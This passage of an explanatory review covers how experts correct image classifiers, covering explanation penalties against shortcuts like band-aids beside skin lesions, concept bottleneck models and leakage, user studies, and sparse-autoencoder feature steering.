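| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the uncorrected network is no better than guessing. The corrected network does much better, but it still loses 8 to 13 points when only the background changes. It may still rely partly on the agar, or it may do worse on uniform backgrounds because its training data had none.

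The same correction failed on ordinary color images. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background in every run. They point out that the hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range. Penalizing a network for using the wrong evidence helps only if the input also contains the right evidence.

### How a model can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

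The input gradient describes only very small changes to the input. Ross and colleagues themselves note that it can be zero far from the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one class to another. This leaves a gap in the penalty. Suppose the model passes x2 through a steep S-shaped activation function:

output = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·tanh(10·x2)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. When x2 is 1 or −1, tanh(10·x2) is within a hundred-millionth of 1 or −1, and the gradient of the output with respect to x2 is about 0.00000004.

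| Model | Output with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | Gradient on x2 | Output with x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1·x1 + 0·x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·tanh(10·x2) | 1 | almost 0 | 0 |

The third model fits the training data, has almost no penalty, and depends on the band-aid exactly as much as the first. Training can also produce such a model. If the unit computes tanh(a·x2), its gradient at x2 = 1 shrinks as a grows beyond about 0.77, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty by increasing a while the model still relies on the shortcut. Counterexamples avoid this problem because they affect the prediction loss directly. For a benign example with x2 = −1, the model outputs 0 instead of 1, and this error increases the loss.

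*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the penalty but applies it to the largest gradient found in a neighborhood of each training example, where only the marked pixels vary. In the model with tanh, the gradient at x2 = 0 is 5, so a neighborhood that reaches from 1 to 0 exposes the shortcut, but one that reaches only to 0.9 does not, because the gradient there is still only 0.0000003. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues try three approximations: random sampling, a gradient-based search, and calculating an upper bound.

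They report accuracy on the worst group, meaning the kind of image on which the model does worst. For the dermatologist, this might be malignant lesions with a band-aid. The last column shows the best of the three approximations:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ross penalty | Neighborhood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with gray squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% (upper bound) |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% (sampling) |
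| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% (upper bound) |

On skin lesions, the Ross penalty lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%, whereas the sampling version raised it to 87.3%. No version was best on every dataset. On plants, sampling reached only 66.5% accuracy on the worst group, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs, so the result of a single run would have been nearly meaningless.

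### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a person expects, and faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. In the tanh model, nearly all the gradient falls on x1, the lesion. An expert would find this explanation plausible, but it is not faithful, because removing the band-aid moves the output from 1 to 0. Penalties on explanations train directly for plausibility. They improve the model's behavior only if the explanation stays faithful during training.

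In gender classification, a network's heatmaps can become much more reasonable with little change in its accuracy. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a person reviewed Grad-CAM heatmaps for 750 photographs of men and women and found 232 unreasonable, for instance because they highlighted a bicycle. The person then drew the correct region for 295 images, including some that the network had misclassified despite a reasonable heatmap. The training method, GRADIA, penalizes the difference between the heatmap and the drawing. On 750 test images, the share of heatmaps that a majority of three judges found reasonable rose from 45.2% to 81.6%. Accuracy rose from 82.13% to 82.93%, a difference of six images that was not significant.

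The additional supervision helped more when training data were scarce. GRADIA improved a standard measure of classification quality by 7.7% with one training image per class and by 1.9% with 50. Gao and colleagues also compared it with an older method that generates its heatmaps in a separate branch of the network. Whether feedback made that method's heatmaps more plausible depended on the measure. They overlapped more with the human drawings, but the judges called only 5.9% of them reasonable, down from 22.9%, because the heatmaps now included more of the surroundings.

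Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, compared CAIPI, the Ross penalty and a hybrid of the two, using outlines of the people in the photographs to simulate an expert's feedback. These are three of their 23 results for the main network:

| Training | Overlap of heatmap and person (0 to 1) | Accuracy |
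|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.316 | 74.58% |
| CAIPI, setting with the best overlap | 0.502 | 66.10% |
| CAIPI, setting with the best accuracy | 0.343 | 75.42% |

The gain in the last row is about two of the 257 test images. All four runs with the Ross penalty alone were less accurate than the network without feedback.

Satriani and colleagues see a gain in fairness because women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0% in the run with the best overlap. But on 257 images, those percentages work out to roughly 35 women and 30 men misclassified before, and 45 women and 42 men after. The errors became more balanced because the model got worse for both groups, and slightly more so for men. The outlines also include clothing, so this feedback could not have stopped the network from using clothes as a cue.

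A drop in accuracy does not prove that the feedback did harm, because a model that stops using a shortcut will lose accuracy wherever the shortcut still works. In both studies, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a shortcut learned in training could still work on the test. To tell whether accuracy fell because the feedback did harm or because the model stopped using a shortcut, an experimenter has to control the shortcut.

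### A benchmark with known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in a corner, similar to a marker or band-aid beside a lesion; the type of background; or a color cast over the whole image, like one a particular scanner might produce. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. To measure how well a model does when the shortcut is useless, they used test images in which it matched the class only 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes.

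They trained a convolutional network and a transformer, a newer type of network, with each of four additions to the loss:

| Objective | What it adds to the loss | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The prediction loss on a copy that shows only the object | Training inputs |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for a confident answer when the object is covered | Training inputs |
| Invariance | The amount of attribution outside the object | Explanation |
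| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the object's outline | Explanation |

All four methods use the same outline of the object and differ only in how training uses it. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training inputs raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Most of that benefit came from sufficiency, as uncertainty rarely helped.

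Results varied widely between settings around these averages. When the shortcut was weak, the network hardly relied on it and there was little to correct. Sufficiency helped most with squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, both of which disappear when only the object is left. It helped less with a color cast, which also covers the object and so remains when the background is cut out. The penalties on explanations were more competitive in that setting, although their gains were still small. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were combined, and the combination often lost more accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked.

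Dembinsky and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by showing them images that contained only the object and images that contained only the shortcut. The sufficiency objective shifted the networks toward the object most reliably, but it did little to make their explanations more plausible. A different objective produced the best-looking heatmaps.

They measured faithfulness by erasing pixels in the order given by an explanation. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change early when the highest-scoring pixels are erased first, and late when the lowest-scoring ones are. This score didn't follow the other results either. With strongly correlated backgrounds, sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the object, but the explanations became less faithful under all six explanation methods tested. A high score can be misleading partly because a heatmap that highlights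 the colored square is perfectly faithful when the network relies on the square. A faithful explanation is useful for diagnosing a model, but it doesn't show that the model is good.

The benchmark's images are artificial, and its reported gains are somewhat inflated because they use the value of λ that did best on the test images with random shortcuts. The penalties also used the plain input gradient, and the neighborhood version of Ghitu and colleagues might have done better. Still, the results are a strong reason not to accept a better heatmap as proof of a correction. People also tend to judge a model by its heatmap. In a survey of 106 people by Schramowski and colleagues, participants watched a simulated classifier improve to 100% accuracy. Their trust that it had learned the right rule rose if they saw correct explanations or none, but not if the explanations pointed to a wrong rule.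 A penalty that improves only the heatmap therefore removes the evidence that would have made them suspicious.

### How reliable the experts' corrections are

Most of these experiments assume perfect feedback, but people make mistakes, and what they have just seen may influence them. Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who first saw a system succeed relied on it too much. If the same happens when people give feedback on explanations, the order in which a program shows its images could make their corrections worse.

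*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 713 participants. Each participant saw heavily blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a face detector had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The detector did not exist, so the researchers could control when the boxes were wrong. In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were correct for every participant, but the errors came mostly early for some, mostly late for others and were evenly spread for the rest.

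The order of the detector's errors had only a small effect. On difficult images with a wrong box, participants' final box overlapped the wrong one by 19% if most errors had come early, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Seeing the detector fail early apparently made people a little less willing to accept its suggestions. In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. The quality of the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the model in the second.

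Image difficulty mattered far more. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered an average of 88% of the face on easy images but only 62% on difficult ones. A penalty on everything outside the boxes on difficult images would therefore discourage the network from using the remaining 38% of the face. People need no training to find a blurred face, so these results provide little evidence of how well specialists mark subtle signs of disease.

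Good corrections also take time. Gao and colleagues expected that judging heatmaps would be quick, but none of their participants finished within a day, and some took a week. A small number of corrections may be enough, though. In an artificial task, Ross and colleagues could switch a network from one rule to another with 50 annotated examples, 0.2% of the data, as long as every training batch included some of them. Ghitu and colleagues found that their method still worked with masks for 20% of the training images, and that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. An expert with limited time will probably do better by marking a few dozen images carefully than by marking hundreds in a hurry.

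### When to use it and what to measure

Explanation feedback suits the dermatologist's problem because she can point to the band-aid, which lies outside the lesion. She should first use her marks to change the training images, for example by adding copies that show only the lesion or have the band-aid painted over. If such copies would look too unnatural, a penalty is worth trying, and the neighborhood version is the safer choice. Neither approach is likely to help much if the shortcut overlaps the lesion, as a color cast does. If the model misjudges the lesion itself, for instance by classifying a smooth border as irregular, marking regions won't specify the error, and a model with named concepts is easier to correct.

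Before retraining, she should set aside photographs in which band-aids are not correlated with the diagnosis, if necessary by editing band-aids in and out. She can use these to measure how often the prediction changes when only the band-aid does, and how accurate the model is for each diagnosis with and without a band-aid. A successful correction may lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a small drop there is acceptable if accuracy improves on the worst of these combinations. The heatmaps are still useful for finding the next shortcut. If she also uses the set-aside photographs to choose λ, she needs a second set for the final measurement.

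## Letting experts correct named concepts inside the model

When the dermatologist's classifier mistakes a smooth border for an irregular one, she can correct that error directly only if the classifier is a concept bottleneck model. In such a model, an encoder, g, maps the input x to a list of concept values, c = g(x), and a predictor, f, computes the answer from those values alone, so the output is f(g(x)). If she disagrees with a concept's value, she overwrites it and runs f again.

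In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and showed how to build it from an ordinary network. They give one layer a unit for each concept and add a loss that pushes each unit toward the true value of its concept. Training therefore requires examples that people have labeled with concepts as well as answers. For one of their tasks, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, radiologists had labeled ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. An ordinary network may develop features that match such concepts, but someone has to find them after training.

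### A correction worked by hand

Take a model that tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using two concepts, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The weights here are invented for illustration:

score = 2·(striped chest) − 1.5·(white throat) − 0.5

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into the probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow.

| Striped chest | White throat | Score | Probability of Savannah sparrow |
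|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the encoder detects neither concept, the probability of "Savannah" is 0.38 and the model predicts "Le Conte's". If a birdwatcher sees stripes on the chest and sets that concept to 1, the probability rises to 0.82 and the prediction changes to "Savannah".

A true correction can also make the answer worse. Suppose a Savannah sparrow has a striped chest and a white throat, and the encoder misses both. The errors partly cancel, leaving the probability of the correct species at 0.38. If the birdwatcher corrects only the throat, the probability falls to 0.12. Correcting the chest as well raises it to 0.50.

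### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, the predictor f learns from the true concept values, so its training data contains none of the encoder's mistakes. In sequential training, the encoder g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing the sum of the prediction loss and λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets the encoder's outputs depart from the true concepts when that improves the final prediction.

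| Training | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Misclassified birds (200 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the x-rays, the concepts cost no accuracy. On the birds they did, although joint training made up most of the difference.

Correcting the concepts changes which model performs best. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the other two without corrections. Its predictor had been trained on true values, which are what a correction supplies. The other predictors had been trained on the encoder's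 output, so true values differed somewhat from their usual input. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off for joint training, which gives higher accuracy at first but benefits less from corrections. In one jointly trained x-ray model with λ = 0.01, inserting the true values slightly increased the error.

The simulated corrections for birds also helped the model more than real ones are likely to. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept values. A full list of 112 values nearly identifies the species, so a simulated expert who fills it in gives away much of the answer. Koh and colleagues themselves call these results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of one species vary.

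Named concepts can make a model less dependent on shortcuts. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as wing color, so the encoder was trained on each concept against many backgrounds. The dermatologist can't count on this, because if band-aids appear only beside benign lesions, and benign lesions mostly have regular borders, the encoder may learn to treat a band-aid as evidence of a regular border.

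### Fixing one case or fixing the model

Overwriting a concept leaves the weights unchanged, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar photograph. The dermatologist's corrections can improve the model for all cases only if they change something lasting, such as the weights.

One way to apply an expert's corrections to new inputs is to add the corrected values to the training labels and retrain the encoder. Another is to store the corrections and reuse them. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method that learns to reapply earlier corrections. Such a method has to detect when the model is repeating an old mistake, because a correction that suits one blurred photograph may be wrong for another.

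The third way is to edit the predictor. Suppose the birdwatcher decides that a white throat is no evidence against a Savannah sparrow and changes that concept's weight from −1.5 to 0. The prediction then rises from 0.50 to 0.82 for every bird with both concepts, and from 0.12 to 0.38 for every bird with only a white throat. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study in which people chose concepts to remove from a model whose data had changed since training. Their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than fine-tuning.

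But an edit that looks sensible can make later corrections useless. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied this with pictures of two types of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents. The researchers had set the rule that links body parts to types, so they knew the right weight for every concept. Having knees counted against one type, but the encoder detected knees no better than chance. They then required the weight on knees not to be negative, a plausible but wrong constraint that set it to zero, so correcting the knees concept could no longer change the model's prediction.

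Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate, because it no longer used a value that was mostly noise. But knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting. Correcting every concept improved the constrained model by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the original, which ended up more accurate. The edit would have passed an ordinary accuracy check, so anyone who edits a predictor should test it with corrected concepts as well as predicted ones.

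### Concept leakage

Encoders usually output a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, rather than a yes or no. The exact number can carry information about the answer that the concept does not contain. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Suppose half the photographs show Savannah sparrows, half show Le Conte's sparrows, and every bird has a white throat. The true concept value is always 1, so it can't distinguish the species. But the encoder outputs 0.9 for Savannah sparrows and 0.6 for Le Conte's. Both round to "present", so its concept accuracy is perfect. A predictor with score = 20·(white throat − 0.75) then gives a Savannah probability of 0.95 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, so it classifies every photograph correctly. If a birdwatcher looks at a Le Conte's sparrow, confirms the white throat and sets the value to 1, the score rises to 5 and the Savannah probability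 to 0.99, so her correct edit makes the model misclassify the bird.

Joint training encourages this, because the encoder can reduce the prediction loss by passing on extra information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported early evidence from models with a single concept, where the jointly trained model appeared to learn more about the answer than the concept could provide. In independent and sequential training, the encoder learns without the answers, so it isn't rewarded for passing on extra information, though its values may still carry some by accident.

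*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept with this score:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

Here y is the answer, ĉ the predicted concept value and c the true one. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I(ĉ, y) is the amount by which knowing ĉ reduces it. With two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. The leaky throat value removes all of that uncertainty and the true value removes none, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this "task leakage" and distinguishes it from "inter-concept leakage", in which the value for one concept carries information about other concepts.

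A simpler check is to round the model's own concept values to 0 or 1 and measure its accuracy again. Rounding doesn't change which concepts count as present, so a large drop means the predictor was using the exact values. In the throat example, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

Skirzyński and colleagues used this check to explain why correcting concepts made a model less accurate. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to label the concepts for the robot task. A concept model trained on these labels was 71.9% accurate. Correcting one concept per robot with its ground-truth value lowered accuracy to 60.8%, and correcting all of them lowered it to 53.6%, barely better than guessing. Rounding the model's own predictions, without correcting any, caused a similar drop. The harm therefore came mainly from erasing hidden information rather than from the corrections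 themselves.

### Concepts for large image sets and language

This result matters because people rarely have time to label hundreds of concepts, so developers of large concept models usually automate the labeling. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask a language model to list concepts for each class and use an object detector to find them in the training images. Their model converts both images and text into concept values and compares the two, so a user can describe a new class in words without training a new predictor. When each prediction could use only about five concepts, the model's accuracy averaged 71.08% on four image benchmarks, 2.48 points above the best earlier concept model. After training on the target data, it was 3.94 points less accurate than CLIP itself. On datasets it had not trained on, it was 9.84 points less accurate than CLIP.

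High accuracy is weak evidence that such a model uses its concepts as their names suggest. Shi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that a model can be accurate even if its concept layer is random. If a network has 500 internal features, a layer of 1,000 random mixtures of them almost certainly preserves all their information. A linear predictor can then undo the mixing and recover the original classifier, whatever the mixtures are called. Shi and colleagues avoid this kind of predictor by directly matching the concept values of image and text.

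*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts. If a model depends on their meaning, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The test showed strong leakage in the label-free concept bottleneck model, a widely used type that gets its concept labels from CLIP, but no sign of it in the model the paper proposes.

For text, Shi and colleagues cite CB-LLM, which adds a concept layer to a large language model. Skirzyński and colleagues see the same structure in software that has a language model answer fixed questions about an input, then applies a rule to turn the answers into a decision. The questions are the concepts, and a person who disagrees with an answer can change it and apply the rule again.

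### Training models to accept corrections

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent leakage during training by penalizing the information that concept values carry about the image and rewarding the information they carry about the answer. On bird photographs, this lowered the leakage within individual concepts of a jointly trained model from 4.69 to 2.01 on their scale and raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. A second measure, of leakage spread across several concepts, fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. In one independently trained model, leakage within concepts hardly changed (3.77 to 3.58, less than the variation between runs).

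Removing the most useful half of the concepts raised leakage in the jointly trained model to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it. When the concept list leaves out something important, encoding that information in the remaining concept values improves the model's predictions more. The penalty reduces this leakage but can't add the missing concept to the list.

Correcting the listed concepts can't supply information about a missing one. In one version of the robot task, the training data contained only six of ten foot shapes, and the concept list named just those six. With every listed concept corrected, the basic concept model was right for 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. The expert could see that the feet were pointed, but the model had no concept she could use to record that.

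Developers often handle incomplete concept lists by giving the predictor an extra channel of unlabeled values. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that this extra information can be harmless if the model still responds well to corrections. Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions proposed for harmless leakage do not guarantee that it is harmless. The predictor learns which combinations of concept values and unlabeled values occur together. If an expert changes a concept but the unlabeled values stay the same, the result may be a combination that did not occur in training.

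They also tested partial corrections, since few experts will check every concept. Each of their models used 50 concepts to identify birds, and they corrected these one by one, with true values, in 512 random orders. They first tried a known remedy, which adds to the training objective the loss measured after all concepts have been corrected. With this remedy, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the average prediction, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss rose above its starting level at some point.

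Their own addition penalizes each step that makes things worse:

penalty = average of max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before)

With both additions, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst rise fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The share exaggerates the problem somewhat, because even a tiny rise makes an order count as harmful. The smaller average rise is better evidence that the method works, although an expert wouldn't correct concepts in random order.

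### When the expert makes mistakes

All the simulated corrections so far used true values. Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and had a language model with about the same overall accuracy make corrections. These are the results for the basic concept model when its list contained all the relevant concepts:

| Source of the corrected values | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
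|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when limited to correcting a single concept, the one most likely to change the answer. When she corrected more, she also overwrote values that had been right. The language model didn't help at all, because its errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most needed correcting. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful her corrections will be, which depends more on her accuracy on the concepts the encoder gets wrong.

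### What happened when people used these models

Real users also decide which concepts to check and whether to follow the model's answer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in two studies with 705 participants. Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. One group worked without help, a second saw the model's answer, a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could also switch those concepts on or off to see whether the answer changed.

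In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the second, 342 people distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows, using visible features such as a striped chest.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
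| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Participants judged emails more accurately with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and the differences among the three were not significant. But when the model was wrong, seeing its concepts did help: people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Being able to edit the concepts did not improve accuracy further. Participants changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correct ones, but they were no more accurate on emails where they had made a change (82%) than on the others (83%).

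For birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. Participants also corrected more selectively, changing 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. Their accuracy was 88% on birds for which they had edited at least one concept and 79% on the rest.

In both studies, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the editing group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that interaction itself helps, but it is fragile because people who chose to edit may have been more careful, and there was no way to remove equally careless people from the comparison group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not raise accuracy on emails. That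 makes carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

They conclude that concept models help most when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to recognize, and users interact with them. The first two conditions are plausible, but the studies can't separate their effects because the birds were less familiar than the emails and also had clearer concepts. Two of the researchers agreed on 90% of the concept labels for the birds but only 74% for the emails. A study of difficult cases with vague concepts, which are common in medicine, would show which condition matters more.

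Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups with AI support. In both studies, though, people who had edited concepts agreed less strongly than people who had seen only the system's answers that it could outperform a human novice. Those who had edited concepts had probably noticed more of its mistakes.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues had already tested concept models with specialists. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model showed 22 concepts with sliders and classified 70% of these images correctly. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. Some used an accurate version of the model and others used a less accurate one.

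In the skin study, the changes generally made the concept values more accurate or left them about as accurate as before, but they mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gave weight to different concepts than the dermatologists did. The seven specialists who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the five who made none 78.0%, but with so few people even a considerable benefit could have gone undetected. In blackjack, changes helped only with the less accurate model. Showing players the concepts significantly improved their accuracy overall, but changing the concepts did not.

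The comparison with simulated corrections is not quite fair, because users did not intend many of their changes as corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the user moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or 1. By that definition, 45 of the 93 changes in the skin study and 160 of the 243 in blackjack were not error corrections. Users were often testing how the answer would change.

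Furby and colleagues also argue that changing concepts helped the specialists judge when to trust the model. On images where they changed nothing, the specialists agreed with the model 82% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy. On images where they changed concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis only 66% of the time. But people are more likely to change concepts when they already doubt the diagnosis, so the disagreement may have led to the changes rather than resulted from them.

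In both studies, participants made fewer changes over time. Furby and colleagues think that participants first explored how the model responded and then intervened only where necessary. The blackjack results support this, since changes became rarer when the model had identified the cards correctly but stayed at about two per move when it had not. The researchers can't entirely rule out that the novelty of the sliders also wore off. A future study could distinguish the two explanations by inserting obvious concept errors near the end of a session. Participants who had learned when to intervene would still correct them, while those who had lost interest would not.

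## Changing the features and weights of a trained network

The dermatologist's classifier has no named concepts to correct. But if it has learned to recognize band-aids, they produce some pattern in its activations, and anyone with access to the network can look for that pattern and change it. Changing activations is an easy way to try out a correction before making a lasting change to the weights.

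### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single units are often a poor place to look. A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature has its own direction, meaning its own mixture of units, but then a single unit responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, define it with two equations:

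z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations in one layer, z is a much longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from z. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function σ sets a feature to zero unless its value reaches a threshold. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in z that are not zero)

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Nobody chooses the features in advance. The autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 are active at a time on average.

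A layer with two units can show why the second term helps. Suppose the layer represents three features: an irregular border in the direction (1, 0), a ruler in the direction (0, 1) and a band-aid in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with only a band-aid produces the activations x = (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 × (0.6, 0.8). The same activations could come from a border at 1.2 and a ruler at 1.6. Both descriptions rebuild x perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the first because it uses one feature instead of two. An encoder can find the one-feature description by measuring how far x extends in each direction, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With a threshold of 1.8, only the band-aid remains. The same threshold also leaves only the correct feature for a border alone, (2, 0), and for a ruler alone, (0, 2).

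The features come without names. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) name the features of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For each feature, they collect the images that activate it most and find the text that best fits the average of those images. Such a name is a guess from examples. A feature with a sensible name is also weak evidence about how a network works, since autoencoders can find such features even in networks with random weights. The list of features may be incomplete too, so the dermatologist can't conclude that her classifier ignores band-aids just because no feature is named after them.

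### Ranking features and moving a slider

Labarta and colleagues built their method into SemanticLens, a web tool for investigating one prediction at a time. The user picks an image, and the tool ranks the features by attribution:

R = a × ∂y/∂a

Here a is the feature's activation and ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the score y of the chosen class changes with it. CNNPruner's sensitivity score uses the same estimate, but for the loss and without the sign. A feature with a high R is a candidate cause of the prediction. To test it, the user moves a slider m between −1 and 1, which rescales the activation:

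a′ = a × (1 + m)

At −1 the feature is off, at 0 it is unchanged, and at 1 it is twice as strong. Suppose the dermatologist looks at a malignant lesion with a band-aid beside it. The score for "malignant" is 1.5 and the score for "benign" is 3. The band-aid feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the benign score, so its attribution for "benign" is 2. If nothing else depends on the feature, the slider has these effects:

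| m | Band-aid feature | Score for "benign" | Probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 0.03 |

In a real network the score rarely changes linearly, so the tool has to run the later layers again to find the new prediction. The slider also can't introduce a feature that is absent, because any multiple of zero is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen instead set a feature to a fixed value, whatever it was before.

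In an example close to the dermatologist's problem, Labarta and colleagues overlaid the word "regular" on an image of a melanoma, and a version of CLIP for skin lesions then misclassified it. The feature with the highest attribution responded to text, and turning it off restored the correct diagnosis.

Turning off one feature can weaken another if their directions overlap. In the layer with two units, an irregular border and a band-aid together produce (2, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (3.2, 1.6). The encoder measures the band-aid at 3.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 3.2, although its true strength is 2, because the border's direction partly overlaps with the band-aid's. Turning the band-aid off subtracts 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The border alone would have given (2, 0), so the correction also removed part of the evidence for a malignant lesion. A larger layer has more room to separate directions,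 but its features usually still overlap somewhat.

### Eight experts with sliders

Labarta and colleagues gave SemanticLens to eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering. Each session lasted about 40 minutes and covered two known faults in CLIP. In the first, text visible in a photograph overrode what the photograph showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the predicted job toward one of lower status. Participants first saw only the ranked features, then also got the sliders.

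All eight participants corrected both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. The second task may have been easier, and participants always did it after some practice on the first. One participant fixed the first fault after four attempts without recognizing what was wrong or which feature was responsible.

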